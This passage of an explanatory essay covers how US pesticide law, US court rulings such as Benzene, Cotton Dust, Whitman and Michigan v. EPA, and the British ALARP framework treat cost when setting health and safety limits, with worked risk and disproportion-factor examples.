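The EPA proposed to grant the petition in 2015. In 2017, under a new administration, it denied the petition, saying the science was unresolved. The Ninth Circuit ruled in April 2021 that this was not a lawful reason to leave the tolerances in place, because the Act lets the agency keep a tolerance only if it finds the tolerance safe. The EPA revoked them all that August. Growers sued, and in November 2023 the Eighth Circuit reversed the revocation because the EPA's own staff had identified 11 crops on which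 use might be safe. In December 2024 the agency proposed to keep the tolerances for those crops and revoke the rest.

The Delaney Clause could not have applied to chlorpyrifos, because the feared harm is to the brain and not cancer. The new test did apply and excluded cost as a defence, so the two sides fought over safety for more than fifteen years. By comparison, the FDA took just over two years to withdraw Red No. 3 after campaigners petitioned against the dye, because the only question was whether it caused cancer in rats, and the agency had answered that in 1990.

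### Weaker or stronger?

The Act did weaken protection in one respect, by replacing the ban on carcinogenic residues that became more concentrated in processed food with a limit. In September 1996 the EPA withdrew the Delaney revocations that had not yet taken effect. The Act also lets the agency assume realistic residues. The EPA says that some of its assessments assume food always contains the legal maximum, while others use measured or expected levels, which are usually lower and make a tolerance easier to justify.

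The Environmental Working Group replied that the clause had never covered much, and estimated that it applied to perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides. In tests of baby food that the group commissioned in 1995, the most common pesticide was iprodione, a probable human carcinogen. This was legal because the baby food contained less iprodione than the raw fruit and vegetables. For nearly all uses outside the clause, the old law had let officials weigh economic benefits against health, and the Act largely ended that.

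Both parts of this argument are somewhat overstated. According to FoodReview, the EPA had rarely considered benefits when it set new tolerances for raw food, so removing benefits from the law changed less than it seems. Wilson thought the tenfold margin for children was "a symbolic victory", because few substances are much more dangerous to infants than to adults and the EPA could already demand the necessary tests. The 1999 restrictions suggest that he underestimated the margin's effect.

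The National Research Council's 1987 comparison is rough, but it is still the best available guide to cancer risk. In it, a one-in-a-million limit on all food removed far more risk than strict enforcement of the clause. The Act is much closer to that limit. On that evidence, it strengthened protection against cancer from pesticides overall, and it certainly strengthened protection against other harms. But consumers lost a rule that outsiders could enforce without winning an argument about the size of the risk.

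### Why the other clauses stayed

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 did not repeal the Delaney Clause, although newspapers widely reported that it had. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the Act did not amend the section that contains the clause. Congress instead changed the definition of "food additive" to exclude pesticide residues, so the clause no longer applied to them. It still governs other additives, and its companion clause still governs colours.

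Congress left the clause in place for additives partly because nothing forced it to deal with them in 1996. The court-approved timetable covered only pesticides. The FDA had already found ways to avoid applying the clause to packaging and to impurities in dyes, so food companies faced few imminent bans. The rule for children had persuaded environmental groups to give up the clause for pesticides. A bill to permit carcinogenic colours would have needed a comparable concession, and there was no obvious one to offer.

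Legislators had also long regarded pesticide residues differently from food additives. Wilson points out that residues in processed food are an unavoidable result of growing the crops, and that nobody adds them for a purpose. Manufacturers choose to add dyes and flavourings, so a ban on those is easier to defend and less costly.

Congress dealt separately with saccharin, the one additive whose loss would have caused an outcry. Three days after the pesticide law took effect, another Act extended the saccharin moratorium to 2002.

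## How US courts read safety statutes that say little about cost

Judges in the Delaney cases had unusually clear words to apply, but most American safety statutes state an agency's goal in a short phrase, such as protecting health "to the extent feasible" or with "an adequate margin of safety", and mention cost only in passing or not at all. When an industry objects to the expense of a rule, a court has to decide whether the agency must weigh cost, may weigh it, or is forbidden to. American courts reached all three conclusions between 1980 and 2015.

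### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene, which is found in petrol and used to make plastics and rubber, can cause leukaemia in people who breathe a lot of it for years. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, limited it to 10 parts per million of air, averaged over a working day. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 part per million.

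The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines any workplace standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic materials, it also tells the Secretary of Labor to choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer "material impairment of health" over a working life. OSHA relied on the toxic-materials provision. It presumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and then set the limit at the lowest level the industry could manage. When it proposed the benzene rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, not on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous.

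The evidence that benzene causes leukaemia came from heavy exposures. OSHA estimated that the new limit would cost about $266 million in equipment and up to $205 million in first-year running costs, and would benefit 35,000 workers. The initial cost per worker was $1,390 in the rubber industry, where most of them worked, and $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to rely on that figure, partly because it thought nobody could quantify the benefit precisely.

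In July 1980, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene rule by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the *Benzene* case. No majority agreed on the reasoning. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote for a plurality that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. The plurality required OSHA to show, before tightening a limit, that the existing one left a "significant risk" that a change could reduce. It did not decide whether OSHA would then have to compare costs with benefits.

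Stevens found support in the Act's history. An early draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Dominick asked what employers were supposed to do about mosquitoes in Florida, and the Senate changed the word to "material". The government replied that this change excluded trivial harms, not small chances of serious ones. That is a good reading, since leukaemia is a material impairment however unlikely it is. Stevens's stronger point was that OSHA itself had excused workplaces below 0.5 parts per million from monitoring and medical checks. It did so largely because the benefit was too small to justify the cost, although on its own theory workers there were still at risk.

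Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act on it. The examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them. He said the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

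The industry's own estimate was much closer to Stevens's second example, a risk of 1 in 1,000, than to his first, 1 in a billion. Two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers comes to 15 deaths over a 45-year career, or 1 in 2,000. OSHA lost because it had never made a finding on the size of the risk, and Stevens added that the Court was expressing no opinion on what findings the evidence would support.

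The other justices in the majority gave different reasons. Justice Powell would also have required costs to bear a reasonable relationship to benefits. He argued that thousands of substances pose significant risks, so an agency that ignores cost will spend too much on some and protect workers less overall. Chief Justice Burger mentioned the agency's power to ignore de minimis risks. Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had avoided the hardest question, whether to disregard possible deaths because preventing them costs too much, and had unconstitutionally left it to the Secretary.

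*The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law-review comment on the case, called the decision a major setback for OSHA. The agency deleted the parts of its cancer policy that required it to set the lowest feasible level automatically, and began to estimate risks. By 1986, when trade unions asked the D.C. Circuit to intervene over benzene in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*, the court could call it "undisputed" that the chemical posed significant health risks. In 1987 OSHA again adopted the limit of 1 part per million that it had set in 1978. This time it estimated that a career at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and a career at 1 part per million about 10.

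### Cotton dust and "feasible"

Within a year, the Court again faced the question the plurality had left open. Dust in cotton mills causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which begins with a tight chest on Mondays and can end in permanent disability. About one in twelve current and retired cotton workers had the most disabling form. In 1978 OSHA limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air in yarn making, 750 in weaving and 500 in other work, and estimated the cost to industry at $656.5 million.

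This time OSHA had data, indicating that about 25 per cent of yarn workers would have at least the mildest form of byssinosis at 500 micrograms, the limit the industry wanted, and about 13 per cent at 200. OSHA rejected a union's request for a limit of 100 because mills lacked the technology to reach it. The manufacturers could not seriously call the risk insignificant, so they argued instead that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's cost and its benefits.

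In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), known as *Cotton Dust*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, five to three, the argument that OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. Justice Brennan's majority opinion relied on dictionaries to define "feasible" as "capable of being done". He concluded that Congress had already weighed costs against workers' health when it chose that word, so OSHA was not to weigh them again. He noted that Congress had asked for such comparisons plainly when it wanted them, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which allows federal projects if their benefits exceed their estimated costs. He also reasoned that if a cost-benefit test supported an exposure limit of 1,000 micrograms per cubic meter and feasibility supported 500, OSHA would have to choose 1,000, and the feasibility requirement would never have any effect.

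The Reagan administration took office before the decision, and its Secretary of Labor asked the Court to send the rule back for further consideration, but the Court refused. It held that OSHA need not balance costs against benefits, and went further by describing any standard that struck a different balance from Congress's as inconsistent with the Act. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), the independent body that hears employers' appeals, had required a weighing of "all relevant cost and benefit factors" in the 1970s. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), it acknowledged that the Court's reading of "feasible" ruled that out.

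Cost still mattered. A limit that would ruin the industry is not feasible, and Brennan suggested that OSHA might not be able to demand five respirators where one protects a worker equally well. The significant-risk test could also exclude a whole group of workers from protection before OSHA considered feasibility. A lower court had told OSHA to reconsider the dust limit for cottonseed oil mills. According to the Justice Department, all the medical experts agreed that the dust in those mills was more than a nuisance and recommended medical surveillance of the workers. But in 1985 OSHA concluded that there was not enough evidence of a significant risk that a lower limit would substantially reduce.

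### Air quality limits and the cost of meeting them

The Clean Air Act of 1970 tells the EPA to set national limits for common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1978 the EPA limited lead to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air.

The EPA set its limit on lead in air by working backwards from the amount of lead in children's blood. It decided that a child should have no more than 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Children who breathe the same air have different amounts of lead in their blood, so the average had to be about 15 to keep 99.5 per cent of them below 30. The agency attributed 12 of those 15 micrograms to food, paint, dust and other sources, which left 3 for air. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air adds about 2 micrograms per decilitre to a child's blood, so the limit was 3 divided by 2,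 or 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

St. Joe Minerals, a mining company, claimed that the limit would be disastrous for industry and that the EPA should have considered this when it chose the margin of safety. In *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA*, Chief Judge Wright (1980) answered that economic considerations "play no part" in setting these limits. Another section of the same Act required the EPA to consider cost when it set standards for new factories, so the omission here looked deliberate. The Senate committee had written that existing polluters should either meet the standard or close down. The margin of safety was meant to protect people from hazards that research had not yet found.

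A trade association argued less directly that Congress, worried about economic disruption, had allowed the EPA to guard only against clearly harmful effects, whereas the agency had counted an early change in blood chemistry that a child would not notice. Wright rejected this too, because Congress had wanted the EPA to be cautious and to protect sensitive groups. Since it could not argue about cost, the industry had to dispute what counts as harm, much as food companies under the Delaney Clause had to dispute what counts as a tumour.

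Wright told anyone who found the limit unaffordable to go to Congress. When the EPA announced the standard, it had promised an 18-month study of the economic effects and said that it might itself ask Congress to change the Act if the health protection did not justify those effects.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the EPA could not consider the cost of meeting its air quality limits when setting them. In 1997 the agency had tightened its ozone limit to 0.08 parts per million over eight hours and set its first limits for fine particles, including an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. The Court found it implausible that such "modest words" as "adequate margin" and "requisite" gave the EPA the power to consider cost. Justice Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", and that it would have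 mentioned cost because cost could so easily cancel conclusions about health.

The lower court had also held that the provision unconstitutionally gave the EPA the power to make law. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It read "requisite" to mean sufficient to protect health but not more than necessary, and found that this gave the agency enough guidance. The EPA gets little guidance from that reading when a pollutant has no known safe level, because any limit above zero leaves some people at risk and the agency cannot reject a lower limit as too expensive. Justice Breyer addressed this problem in a separate opinion. He agreed that the EPA could not consider cost but thought it could consider which risks people ordinarily accept, so the Act did not require it to eliminate every risk and ruin industry.

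Cost matters again once the EPA has set a limit, because states must write plans to meet it and can consider cost when they choose which polluters to restrict. Under the original timetable, as Wright described it, states had nine months to submit plans and had to meet the health limits "as expeditiously as practicable" and within three years of approval, with a possible two-year extension. Many cities missed these deadlines, and in 1990 Congress gave Los Angeles, the area with the worst ozone, twenty years to meet the ozone limit.

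Cost can also decide who pays for the clean-up. The Clean Air Act requires states to stop emissions that "contribute significantly" to unhealthy air in states downwind. The EPA divided the burden according to how much pollution each state could remove at a given cost per ton, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) approved this method in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation*. Scalia, who had written *Whitman*, dissented, complaining that the agency had turned "significantly" into "amounts which are inexpensive to eliminate". He was consistent in following the text, but the practical objection to his reading is strong, since a state that had already installed expensive controls could have had to cut as much as one that had done nothing. Cost can't raise the pollution limit under this arrangement, but it influences how many years people breathe air that exceeds it.

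### Vinyl chloride and the two steps

Congress wrote a separate and stricter provision, section 112 of the Clean Air Act, for especially dangerous pollutants. It required the EPA to list them and set emission limits that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". For a carcinogen with no safe dose, that could mean no emissions at all, and so the closure of whole industries. Listing a pollutant started a legal timetable for setting a standard. The EPA avoided the problem by listing only eight pollutants in twenty years, and it set standards for seven. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, attributed this record to a basic dispute over which factors the agency could consider and how much risk was acceptable.

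Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, causes a rare liver cancer. In 1976 the EPA required plants to use the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 per cent. According to the D.C. Circuit, the agency believed it could ensure that the costs were not "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction. To settle a lawsuit by an environmental group, the EPA proposed in 1977 to halve the main limit from 10 parts per million to 5 and adopt a goal of zero. It withdrew the proposal in 1985, citing feasibility and cost.

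The Natural Resources Defense Council challenged the withdrawal, and in 1986 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*. The dissent pointed out that the Act left the margin of safety to the Administrator's judgment and did not mention feasibility. The full court reheard the case and decided it unanimously in July 1987. Robert Bork, who had argued the textile industry's side in *Cotton Dust*, wrote the opinion.

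Bork held that the Administrator must first decide what level is "safe", using only evidence about health. He rejected the environmentalists' position that emissions must be zero whenever the EPA could not identify a safe level, and the EPA's position that it could start from the best available technology. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), identifies the EPA's error as considering cost and feasibility in this first step. Bork cited *Benzene* for the point that safe need not mean risk-free, so the Administrator could accept the sort of risk that people accept in everyday life. In the second step, the Administrator decides how far below the safe level to go to provide an ample margin, and can consider cost and feasibility. A week later, another panel of the court applied a similar division to the licensing of nuclear reactors.

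The ruling required the EPA to state how much risk it considered safe, which it had avoided for seventeen years. The EPA first applied the process to benzene, this time in the air around factories. Travis (1988) reported that the agency proposed four acceptable risk levels that varied by equipment, with one figure for storage tanks and another for certain process vents. Travis preferred a single method that accounted for the number of people exposed and that agencies could also use under other laws.

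The EPA's two cancer risk figures, 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person and a target of 1 in 1 million for as many people as possible, come from its final benzene rule of 1989. The most exposed person breathes the highest outdoor concentration for 70 years. The EPA considers cost only when applying the second figure. If a factory exposes its nearest neighbour to a risk of 3 in 10,000, the owner must cut that risk by two-thirds, whatever the cost. Suppose the factory then exposes 2,000 people further away to a risk of 5 in 1 million each, and a $20 million filter would bring that below 1 in 1 million. Over 70 years of exposure, the filter would have at most about a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a cancer in that group, and the EPA could decide not to require it.

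The first step is less rigid than this example suggests. The EPA called 1 in 10,000 a presumption and said it would also consider the number of people exposed and the uncertainty of the estimates. It could therefore accept a somewhat higher risk without mentioning cost.

In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself instead of waiting for the EPA to do so. It also required the EPA to start by setting limits for each industry based on what the cleanest plants were already achieving. For existing plants the minimum was the average performance of the best 12 per cent, and the agency could consider cost only in deciding whether to set stricter limits. Within eight years of each standard, the EPA must check whether the remaining risk leaves an ample margin of safety, and Congress let it keep using the 1989 benzene method for this. Under the 1990 law, the EPA must consider further limits when the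 most exposed person's risk is above one in a million, a figure Keating reads as a goal. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit agreed with the EPA that it need not reduce every risk to that level.

The change at least made it easier for the EPA to set standards, because engineers could measure what the best plants emitted and the agency no longer had to decide how much cancer was acceptable before acting. Over the next fifteen years or so, it set standards for well over a hundred kinds of industrial source.

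### Entergy and Michigan

In two later cases, the Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about cost. *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) concerned power plants that draw in river water for cooling, crushing or trapping huge numbers of fish and larvae at the intakes. The Clean Water Act requires these intakes to reflect the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". Recycling the cooling water would cut the deaths by up to 98 per cent, but the EPA estimated that converting the large existing plants would cost $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the rule it chose. That rule required plants to reduce the number of fish trapped against their screens by 80 to 95 per cent.

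Scalia, again writing for the Court, held that the EPA could compare costs with benefits, since the "best" technology might be the most efficient one rather than the one that saves the most fish. The environmentalists relied on *Whitman*, but he thought that silence here might be "nothing more than a refusal to tie the agency's hands". Justice Stevens, who wrote the *Benzene* plurality, dissented because Congress had mentioned cost-benefit comparisons elsewhere in the Act but not in this provision. Brennan had made the same argument in *Cotton Dust*. After the ruling, the EPA wrote a new rule that let permit officials weigh costs against benefits plant by plant.

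In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Court went further and required the agency to consider cost. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act treated power plants separately, letting the EPA regulate their hazardous emissions, such as mercury, only if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding on health grounds and left cost until it decided how strict the limits should be. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of cutting the hazardous pollutants that it could put in dollars came to only $4 million to $6 million a year. But the same filters would also catch fine particles, which raised the estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

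In Michigan v. EPA (2015), Justice Scalia wrote for five justices that nobody would call it "appropriate" to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits. He compared the EPA to someone who decides to buy a Ferrari without considering the price because he plans to consider it when he chooses the sound system. Justice Kagan replied for the four dissenters that the EPA had considered cost repeatedly in setting the emission limits, and that the Clean Air Act tied the minimum limits to what the cleanest plants already did. Her account is closer to how the agency works, but it doesn't explain why cost should be irrelevant to the initial decision to regulate. The ruling had little effect on emissions because the rule stayed in force and most plants had already complied or were about to. In 2016 the EPA considered cost and again found that regulation was appropriate.

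### After the end of deference

| Case | Key words | What the agency did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Benzene* | "reasonably necessary or appropriate" | Set the lowest feasible limit | Lost: significant risk comes first |
| *Cotton Dust* | "to the extent feasible" | Set the lowest feasible limit | Won: no balancing |
| *Lead Industries*, *Whitman* | "requisite to protect the public health" | Ignored cost | Won: cost excluded |
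| *Vinyl Chloride* | "ample margin of safety" | Considered cost throughout | Lost: cost excluded from the first step |
| *Entergy* | "best technology available" | Weighed cost | Won: balancing allowed |
| *Michigan* | "appropriate and necessary" | Ignored cost at the first step | Lost: cost required |

The statutes' key words explain the outcomes better than their silence about cost does. Judges kept cost out of the definition of safety where Congress named health as the goal, but left room for it where the statute referred to technology. The word "appropriate" worked against the agency both times because it let judges ask whether a sensible person would take the action at all. The pattern is too loose to predict a new case with confidence, and five justices might have read "appropriate" differently in another year.

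Some of these results also depended on deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Entergy* the Court asked only whether the EPA's reading was reasonable. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. The Court said that older rulings that relied on deference remain binding, so *Entergy* stands. Agencies also keep discretion where Congress gave it to them, and the Court, citing *Michigan*, gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that grants it.

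The change matters most for statutes that no court has yet interpreted. Under the old approach, one administration could read a statute's silence on cost as permission to weigh it, the next could read the same silence as a prohibition, and courts might accept both readings. Now a court's first interpretation is likely to last until Congress changes the law. This makes it harder for an agency to create or weaken a cost-blind standard by reinterpreting a statute.

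An administration can still change the figures. In 2025 the EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to the climate damage that its rules avoid. In its January 2026 analysis of a gas turbine rule, it said it would also stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because its past estimates had implied more precision than the science supported, but that it would still estimate the tons of pollution.

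Leaving out the dollar value of reducing fine particles should make no legal difference to the national air quality limits, since *Whitman* bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets them. It could matter a great deal wherever the EPA has to justify a cost. Almost all the benefits of the power plant rule in *Michigan* came from reducing fine particles. Without a dollar value for those benefits, the rule's $9.6 billion cost would be at least 1,600 times its remaining benefits of at most $6 million. The uncertainty the EPA cites is real, but leaving a benefit out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and the evidence on fine particles rules out zero more clearly than any other figure.

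## How "as low as reasonably practicable" weighs cost against risk

The British Parliament has written cost into safety duties since at least 1911, whereas American judges had to infer from a few words of statute what Congress thought about cost. A British mine owner or employer must make the work safe so far as is "reasonably practicable", and the cost of a precaution helps to decide whether that precaution is reasonably practicable. Engineers more often speak of ALARP, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, treats the two phrases as the same test.

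### The miner's widow

A collapsing wall crushed a miner at Marine Colliery in South Wales on 6 November 1947, according to *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a thread on a forum for safety professionals. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the newly nationalised mines, relying on the Coal Mines Act 1911. The Act gave the owner an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (a passage miners used to get to work), according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr. The owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

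Lord Justice Asquith's explanation of "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) is still the usual starting point. He said the term is narrower than "physically possible" and requires a mine owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner has done enough if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and the risk is insignificant beside it. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine, but it had to justify leaving the road in question as it was, and it lost.

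Regulators have since drawn a stricter rule from this than Asquith explicitly stated. He said that gross disproportion is enough to excuse the owner, but he did not say what happens when a precaution costs somewhat more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, cites its reading of *Edwards* when it tells inspectors that an operator can reject a practicable measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) prints a version of Asquith's sentence that begins "Only if". Asquith's remark that the risk must be insignificant beside the sacrifice supports the strict reading. However, the forum thread reports that the House of Lords left out the word "grossly" when it decided a similar mining case, *Marshall v Gotham*, in 1954.

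### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the duty to almost every employer. Section 2 requires an employer to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare of employees, and section 3 creates a similar duty towards the public. Breaching either duty is a crime. Injured workers can't sue under these sections. Judges still interpret them through the older compensation cases, as the casebook chapter *Reasonably practicable* points out, so courts use a test from a widow's claim for damages to help decide whether a company has committed an offence.

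Section 40 of the Act reverses the usual burden of proof. Once the prosecution has shown that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this reversal is compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because an employer is well placed to know what else it could have done.

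If the evidence on a precaution is evenly balanced, the employer loses. In the American *Benzene* case, by contrast, the regulator, OSHA, had to show a significant risk before it could tighten the benzene limit.

British courts objectively assess the sacrifice a safety measure requires, without considering the employer's finances. The Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise does not accept affordability alone as an argument against a measure. ALARP differs in this respect from the American feasibility standard, which sets the limit at the most an industry can bear.

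### Three regions of risk

Asquith's test includes no numbers. Those came from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the "tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power. He thought public opinion should underlie judgements about tolerable risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion.

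HSE responded with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. A minister told the House of Lords that HSE had published it in February 1988 as a contribution to public discussion (Hansard, 16 March 1988). HSE noted that using the word "tolerable" for industrial risk was new. It revised the document in 1992 and extended the scheme to other industries in 2001 in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. Bill Callaghan, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, said at the launch of the 2001 document that it started from the view that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated" (quoted in EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*).

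The framework sorts risks by a person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Region | Workers | Public | What the regulator expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Take every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
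| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep up good practice, with little attention from inspectors |

The ceiling for the public is ten times lower than for workers because others impose the risk on the public for the sake of society as a whole. ONR describes "tolerable", which here does not mean acceptable, as a willingness to live with a risk in return for certain benefits, so long as somebody is controlling it properly and will reduce it further when they can.

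These levels are high by American standards because they are yearly. Living for 70 years at the public ceiling would carry a risk of about 7 in 1,000, which is 70 times the EPA's usual lifetime cancer limit of 1 in 10,000 for a factory's nearest neighbour. Seventy years at the lower boundary comes to 70 in a million, not far below that limit. The comparison is rough, since the EPA counts cancers and HSE counts deaths, but the British scheme leaves alone some risks that the EPA would at least consider reducing.

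The boundaries affect how inspectors spend their time more than what the law requires. The duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies in all three regions, so an operator with a risk of 1 in 5 million must still take a cheap precaution, although inspectors won't usually pursue it.

### Good practice instead of arithmetic

Most employers never do these calculations. ONR and HSE first ask whether an operator has adopted "relevant good practice", the standards that the regulator recognises as satisfying the law when properly applied. These come from approved codes of practice, standards bodies, industry associations and established practice in the trade. Where good practice clearly fits an everyday hazard and the operator has adopted all of it, ONR generally does not ask for a cost-benefit comparison, because the people who developed the standard will already have considered what was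 reasonably practicable.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* bars operators from using a cost-benefit calculation to avoid good practice unless their alternative is demonstrably at least as effective. Suppose a code calls for a £4,000 guard on a metal press, and a factory owner calculates that in his workshop it would prevent only £300 worth of injuries. He still has to fit the guard. For him the balancing test works like a fixed rule, because the people who wrote the code had already weighed cost against risk.

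The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) compares an existing plant with the standards for a new one, and the operator must close each gap unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR accepts that an old plant may satisfy ALARP at a higher risk than a new one.

Explicit calculation matters most where no established practice fits or an accident could be very serious. Even then, ONR wants several independent arguments for safety, so that the case does not depend on one estimate. ONR does not use the framework for security decisions, because saboteurs plan and adapt, and it does not think anyone can estimate that risk numerically as engineers do for a valve failure.

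### A measure that costs £1 million

Suppose a chemical plant exposes 100 neighbours to a yearly death risk of 9 in 100,000, just under the public ceiling. A new containment system would cost £1.0 million, last 30 years and reduce the risk to 7 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths avoided is

100 people × 30 years × 2/100,000 = 0.06.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the value placed on the lost life, and the rest covers costs such as lost output. The benefit of the system is therefore 0.06 × £2,264,000, or about £136,000, and its cost is 7.4 times that.

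The operator then applies a disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than the benefit a safety measure's cost must be before the operator can refuse the measure. No court has fixed a factor, and HSE has no formula for setting it. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from the figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

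| Disproportion factor | Most the operator must spend | The £1.0 million system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain cost-benefit test) | £136,000 | May refuse |
| 2 (low public risk) | £272,000 | May refuse |
| 10 (high public risk) | £1,358,000 | Must install |

Since 9 in 100,000 is close to the ceiling, a factor near 10 is appropriate and the operator must install the system. If the same system cut the risk from 3 to 1 in 100,000, it would avoid as many deaths, but the factor would be lower. If, for illustration, the factor rises in a straight line from 2 at the bottom of the tolerable region to 10 at the top, it would be about 4.3 at 3 in 100,000, and the operator could refuse. Unlike plain cost-benefit analysis, ALARP gives more weight to a life saved from a high risk than to one saved from a low risk.

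HSE lets operators discount future safety benefits at 1.5 per cent a year. This reduces the £136,000 to about £109,000 and the most the operator must spend to £1.09 million, so the system only just passes. With 50 neighbours it would fail, although each would face the same risk as before. The ceiling applies to each person separately, but below it people with more neighbours are better protected.

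Some of HSE's other rules favour safety. Its checklist doubles the value of preventing a death from cancer, which would reduce the ratio in the example to 3.7. The Delaney Clause also treats cancer specially, but much more strictly. HSE also warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a cost which exceeds the limit by less than that is not a compelling reason to refuse a safety measure. A £3 million system would cost 22 times its benefit, but even that might not justify refusing it if the risk estimate was poor.

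The amount a company is expected to spend can still look small compared with the harm an accident would cause. HSE gives the example of a plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year over 25 years. Using 2003 values, HSE puts the benefit of eliminating the risk at £9,283 and expects the company to spend up to roughly £93,000.

The usual objection to the factor is that it wastes money. The £1.0 million system costs nearly £17 million for each death avoided, and if other precautions were available at £2.3 million a death, the same sum would prevent seven times as many. This objection would be strong if a public health service were spending the money, but a chemical company that doesn't install the system keeps the £1.0 million while its neighbours remain at risk. The company also produces the risk estimate, so it makes some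 sense to require a wide margin before it can rely on its own figures to refuse a precaution.

### How firm the ceiling is

The law does not impose most of the absolute ceiling on risk that textbook descriptions place above ALARP balancing. According to ONR, no legal duty requires a risk to be "tolerable", which is a term from regulatory policy. ONR has turned the framework into nine numerical targets, each with an upper level and a lower objective. The only upper levels that are legal limits are those from the Ionising Radiations Regulations, such as the limit on a worker's dose, normally 20 millisieverts a year. The others are guidance for inspectors.

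If a plant exceeds a legal limit, the operator must restore compliance. If it exceeds one of the other upper levels, ONR will consider closing it. ONR may let it keep running if the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk later and shows that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce it in the short term. So the plant would not automatically have to close if the 100 neighbours faced a risk of 12 in 100,000, which is above the public ceiling.

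ONR has a good reason for some of this flexibility, because ordering a radioactive waste store to shut would leave the hazard in place. But the policy also covers ageing plants, which can often close. Under HSE's checklist, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, yet whether a measure is reasonably practicable depends partly on its cost, so cost has some influence even above the ceiling. ONR limits this influence by demanding a very high degree of disproportion in that range, and it does not normally accept the argument that a plant has only a few years left. New plants must meet the upper levels as a matter of policy.

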